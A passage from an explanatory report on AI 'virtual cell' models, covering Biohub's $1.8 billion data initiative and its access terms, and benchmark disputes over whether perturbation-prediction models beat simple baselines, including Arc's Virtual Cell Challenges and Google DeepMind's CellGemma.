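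They also released cz-benchmarks, an open software package that runs different models on the same tasks and scores them the same way. This meets part of the *Cell* paper's call for common tests. Until then, developers largely wrote their own, and a team that chooses both the test and the scoring can easily make its model look good. CZI helped write both the package and some of the models it will score, but other researchers can read and change the code. The choice of tasks matters more than the software, because a model can score very well at sorting cells into types without being able to predict what a knockdown will do.

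### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Biohub launched the Virtual Biology Initiative in April 2026 as a five-year programme with $500 million of its own money. It will spend $100 million on research outside Biohub and $400 million on producing data and developing instruments internally. It has not said how it will divide the $400 million between data and instruments. The planned instrument work includes cryo-electron tomography, which images frozen cells in near-atomic detail, and microscopes that can follow millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Biohub also wants better tools for engineering cells and tissues, so that scientists can run experiments that are impossible today.

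In October Biohub announced that the total had reached $1.8 billion, which it called the largest coordinated commitment so far to biological data for AI. The sum is made up as follows:

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | The commitment from April |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million | Spending over five years on laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
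| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than $500 million | Existing datasets and repositories, counted at what the government has already spent on them |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | Investment in new technologies and datasets |

More than a quarter of the total is therefore money the US government spent before the announcement. The NIH data may still be valuable, particularly once Biohub has standardised them for training, but they do not add $500 million of new experiments. Excluding the NIH data and Biohub's earlier pledge, the new commitments in October came to about $800 million. The Department of Energy's share covers work with supercomputers, X-rays and automated laboratories across its network, so much of it will pay for things other than measuring how cells respond to perturbations.

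The budget is small relative to Rives's targets. Excluding earlier NIH funding, it comes to $1.3 billion. If the partners spent all of that on sequencing, they would have 13 cents per cell for a dataset of ten billion cells, and about an eighth of a cent per cell for a trillion. Trillions of cells would require much cheaper methods, which may be why Biohub is spending so heavily on instruments. Rives plans to ask drug companies and philanthropies for more money.

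The list of scientific partners changed slightly between the April and October announcements. The Allen Institute, the Broad Institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, the Human Cell Atlas and the Human Protein Atlas appear in both. The Arc Institute, which has its own virtual cell programme, was on the list in April but not in October, when the Gladstone Institutes joined. NVIDIA contributes computing infrastructure and expertise.

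Commercial money has also changed the terms of access. In April Biohub promised to make the data it generated "open and freely available". Under the October arrangement, companies that help pay for data can use them first. *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rives told Axios the companies would have a year of exclusive access, and that he defended this as a necessary incentive. *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (朱, 2026) specifies that the exclusivity applies to data the companies helped develop. According to KSL, Rives said government-funded work will have no such restriction.

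A year is a long time in AI, and the companies that benefit are already among the best placed to train large models. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, one of the three. But drug companies often never publish such data, so publication after a year would still benefit everyone else.

Rives expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five years. He said the work would normally take decades. If companies help pay for that first dataset, other scientists may have to wait until late 2028 to use it. The table shows the status of this and the other main commitments in early December 2026.

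| Milestone | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public platform for cell models and data | None given | Met |
| Common benchmark software with NVIDIA | October 2025 | Met |
| One billion cells from the Billion Cells Project | None given | Undated, with 17 studies under way by April 2026 |
| Perturbation dataset of 120 million cells with Tahoe and Arc | None given | Undated |
| First dataset from the Virtual Biology Initiative | About October 2027 | Pending |
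| Computing system of 10,000 GPUs | 2028 | Pending |
| Accurate predictive models | About October 2031 | Pending, with no stated threshold for accuracy |
| CZI's grand challenge of an AI virtual cell | About 2035 | Pending |

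## Whether the models can predict what a cell will do

While Biohub gathers its data, other researchers have tested existing models on perturbations absent from the models' training data. Nearly all of these tests cover one task, predicting a cell's transcriptome after a knockdown, a drug or a similar change. The models have struggled even with this task, which is a small part of what the *Cell* paper proposes a virtual cell should do.

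### Whether they beat simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) is the main evidence against the models. The researchers tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. One of the five was scGPT, on which CZI built scGenePT. The data came from an experiment that used CRISPR to raise the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

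The models had two simple competitors. The "no change" baseline predicts that the cell will look like an untreated one. The additive baseline adds up the separate effects of the two genes:

*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(untreated)

Here *y* is the activity of some third gene on a logarithmic scale. Suppose it is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after biologists increase the activity of gene A, and 6 after they increase that of gene B. The baseline predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 when they increase both. If the experiment gives 8.2, a neural network that predicted 7.5 is less accurate than this simple sum. If the experiment gives 6, the two genes interact, the baseline is off by 2, and a good model could do better.

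All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline across the 1,000 most active genes. They also did poorly at finding interactions, which the additive baseline cannot predict. The team found 5,035 interactions like the one in the example, and no model was better at finding them than the "no change" baseline, which finds some by luck. In the example it predicts 5, well below the sum of 8, and most real interactions also fall short of the sum. The models rarely predicted that two genes would have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and when they did they were usually wrong.

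For single genes whose perturbation was not in the training data, none of the models tested on this task consistently beat an even simpler baseline, the average response across the training data. A simple linear model trained on perturbations in another cell line made the best predictions. Training on atlases of unperturbed cells helped only slightly more than using random numbers, which is awkward for CZI because CELLxGENE consists mostly of such cells. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code.

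Defenders of the models blame the scoring. If a knockdown changes 30 genes out of thousands, a prediction of no change is right about nearly all of them. A model that finds the 30 but is slightly off on all the others can have a larger average error. Miller and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They scored a deliberately uninformative prediction and a deliberately good one, because a metric that gives both about the same score cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones.

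Across 14 datasets, mean squared error often failed this check, while metrics that use rankings or give more weight to responsive genes consistently passed. On those metrics, neural networks beat the average, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that a network trained to minimise ordinary squared error tends to predict the average response, and that giving more weight to the responsive genes during training improves its predictions.

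Two of the sceptics, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), replied in a talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, that a score based only on the most affected genes cannot penalise a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. Other metrics score baselines too highly. Perturbed cells often differ from untreated ones in the same general way whichever gene biologists silence, so a prediction of the average response can correlate well with the measurements. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

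The models do contain information about particular perturbations, which does not show up in some common metrics. But the baselines they beat are "uninformative", in the words of Miller and colleagues' title, so beating them does not show that a biologist could skip an experiment. In April 2026, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues wrote in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* that "the jury is still out".

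The Arc Institute ran into the same dispute at its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. Arc silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. Teams received the results for 150 genes as training data. Arc used another 50 for a live leaderboard and the last 100 for the final test, BiopharmaTrend reported. It scored models on whether each predicted response was closest to the measured response for the same gene, whether they identified the right differentially expressed genes, and their average error over all genes.

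According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams focused on the other two metrics. The winners, from BioMap Research, gave their neural network simple statistics such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Arc concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", though they had improved at telling perturbations apart and at finding differentially expressed genes.

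Some participants also found ways to raise their scores without predicting the biology any better. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported that rescaling random data could sometimes beat the top models. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, another participant, claudiachu99, predicted the same average untreated cell for every knockdown but set gene activity in the untreated comparison cells to almost zero. The scoring software then treated the most active genes as strongly changed. Many of those genes do change after knockdowns, so the submission scored 10.19 on the training data without using any information about the silenced genes. Arc responded to the weaknesses in its scoring by adding a prize for the best average rank on seven metrics. Altos Labs won it with flow matching, one of the methods the *Cell* paper suggested.

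Larger comparisons have since confirmed how much the results depend on the metric. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. For most datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95, largely because most genes hardly change. Weak perturbations looked easiest to predict on this metric but hardest on metrics that score only the changes. PerturbNet was the best method at recovering differentially expressed genes. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average response the longer the team trained it.

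One model has now clearly beaten the baseline of predicting the average response. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania released on 1 December. CellGemma starts from the average response and predicts only how each response differs from it. The team compared it with eight other methods in 32 test settings. Repeats of the same experiment agree only partly, which limits how well any prediction can match the data. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, against 33% for the average, which takes almost no computation, and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

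### Whether more data will fix it

In Arc's 2025 contest, teams could train their models on 150 gene knockdowns in the same type of cell used for the test. Turbine, a company that had done well with a method far simpler than a neural network, wrote in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that predictions could approach the reproducibility of laboratory work for some perturbations. It added that the contest had been too easy to show that models could generalise between kinds of experiment.

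Arc made the next contest much harder. It silenced genes in six cell lines from different tissues, using three for the leaderboard and three for the final test (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Teams had to predict the effects in each line from only the transcriptomes of undisturbed cells and a list of the silenced genes. This is called zero-shot prediction, because the model was not trained on any perturbations in that type of cell. Arc chose the task because biologists cannot easily perturb many of the cells they care about, such as rare cells or those that do not multiply outside the body. A virtual cell would be useful if it could predict how these cells respond, using results from cells that are easier to perturb.

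The final test covered 300 knockdowns in each of the three lines. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives these results for the top three teams:

| Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab | 0.4399 | Its private Billion Cell Atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets, covering 86 types of cell or condition |
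| X-team, from Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | More than 37 million cells from its own and outside experiments |

Arc combined six metrics into each score, and higher is better, but a score of 0.4399 does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right. Small differences between scores mean little. Arc found that a team could gain or lose 0.004 just by changing how it turned the same average prediction into individual cells, and second and seventh place were only 0.0198 apart.

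The cells were new to the models, but public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 knockdowns. The leading teams looked up what silencing a gene had done in other cells and adjusted the result for the new cell's undisturbed state. Illumina used statistical methods to decide how much weight to give each earlier experiment. Even Xaira, which has a large foundation model, combined the model's predictions with measured responses and corrected them statistically.

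This approach works only for responses that cells have in common. Arc examined the ten best models on the leaderboard data and compared each knockdown's effects across cell lines. The predicted effects had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured effects had a similarity of only 0.55. Part of this gap may be noise, since random measurement errors make even identical responses look less alike. But David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, reached a similar conclusion at the award event, saying that the models did not yet add much to what a biologist would learn from measurements in another cell line.

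The models also predicted too many changes. In the leaderboard data, a knockdown typically produced 22 to 44 differentially expressed genes. Illumina's winning model predicted about 500, and X-team's predicted between 122 and 136. Even if Illumina's 500 included all 44 real ones, more than 90% of its predicted changes would be wrong. In the final test, the models did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line in which the median knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines.

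Illumina's win is good evidence that data help, because its lead over FlowState, in second place, was five times the gap between second and seventh. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement, but the company also had its own algorithm, so the result does not show how much of the lead came from the data. FlowState's two members had no laboratory or foundation model, yet they beat a drug company that had data from tens of millions of cells. They had put a lot of work into making results from 128 studies comparable.

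The results suggest that variety in the training data matters more than volume. Illumina had data from more than 200 cell lines and FlowState from 86 types of cell or condition, while AgingLab, a Korean company that came sixth, had 32. Three teams using different methods are weak evidence, but Li and colleagues found something similar. None of their 13 methods consistently generalised to new cell types, and accuracy tended to fall as the new cells became less like those in the training data. Including more types of cell makes it more likely that one of them resembles the new cell.

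None of this gives the slope of the scaling law that Rives said was unknown. In their 2026 review, Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors still listed it as an open question and called for studies on well-defined benchmarks. CellGemma was trained on 564 million cells, about twice as many as Arc used for its model, STATE, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. But the two models also differ in design, so CellGemma's score alone cannot show how much the extra cells helped. If variety matters most, Biohub would gain more from perturbing new types of cell than from measuring a trillion cells of familiar types.

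### Whether predicting gene activity is enough

Arc describes its contest as a test of whether a model can replace a Perturb-seq experiment, which measures only RNA. A model that predicted every transcriptome perfectly could therefore replace one laboratory method. That would be very useful, but it would leave out most of what the *Cell* paper means by a virtual cell.

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and they can change while RNA stays the same. A drug may block an enzyme within minutes, before any gene has responded. A knockdown may remove a gene's RNA while the existing protein lasts for days. Ordinary single-cell sequencing also doesn't record a cell's position in the tissue or how the cell changes over time.

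Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze want researchers to predict outcomes that biologists care about more directly, such as how fast cells multiply, whether T cells become exhausted, how strongly cells contract and how they interact. They suggest learning to predict these from data that follow cells through space and time.

As for the objection about causes, a model trained on perturbations does learn what a knockdown causes, but it may not learn how the effect comes about. If silencing gene A makes gene C less active, gene A might act on gene C directly or only through gene B. Both possibilities look the same in one cell line, but in a type of cell that does not use gene B, only the direct effect would remain. A model that has learned only the overall effect would predict the same response in both types of cell. Arc found this kind of mistake in 2026, although the contest does not show that it happened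 because the models had not learned how the effects come about.

In a mechanistic simulation, researchers write the steps from cause to effect into the equations. The University of Illinois simulation of a minimal bacterium also follows the cell through space and time, which no model in Arc's contest attempts. Such a simulation is much more useful than a table of predicted RNA to a biologist who wants to know why a cell behaves as it does. But nobody can yet build one for a human cell. Mechanistic simulation therefore cannot yet compete at predicting what a drug will do to a human tumour, though it offers a rival account of what understanding a cell requires.

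Supporters of learned models reply that a model can be useful long before it is complete. Arc says it wants researchers to screen thousands of perturbations on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory. Even a fairly weak model could help with that. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 genes have the effect a biologist wants and that she can test only 200. If she picks at random, she will find about two. If one in ten of the model's top 200 suggestions is right, she will find 20.

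CellGemma offers the first substantial evidence for this reply. Wang and colleagues were working on CAR T cells, immune cells that doctors engineer to attack any cell with a chosen protein on its surface. Some thyroid cancers carry too little of one such protein, GPNMB, for the treatment to work well. To find changes that would raise GPNMB, the team used CellGemma to simulate silencing every gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds. They then tested perturbations in the laboratory that were absent from the model's training and evaluation data. Some of the compounds increased the amount of GPNMB on the cancer cells, and the CAR T cells killed more of them.

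This partly answers the objection about proteins, since the team predicted RNA and got a useful change in a protein and in how cells behaved. It does not answer Burke's objection, because a biologist can already look up a knockdown in a well-studied cell line and test the best candidates in her own cells. A model has to offer more than that to be worth using. It can cover drugs that nobody has tested, as CellGemma did, or predict how her cells will differ from the well-studied ones. Predicting those differences remains difficult, since the compounds' effects on GPNMB and on killing varied from one cancer cell line to another.
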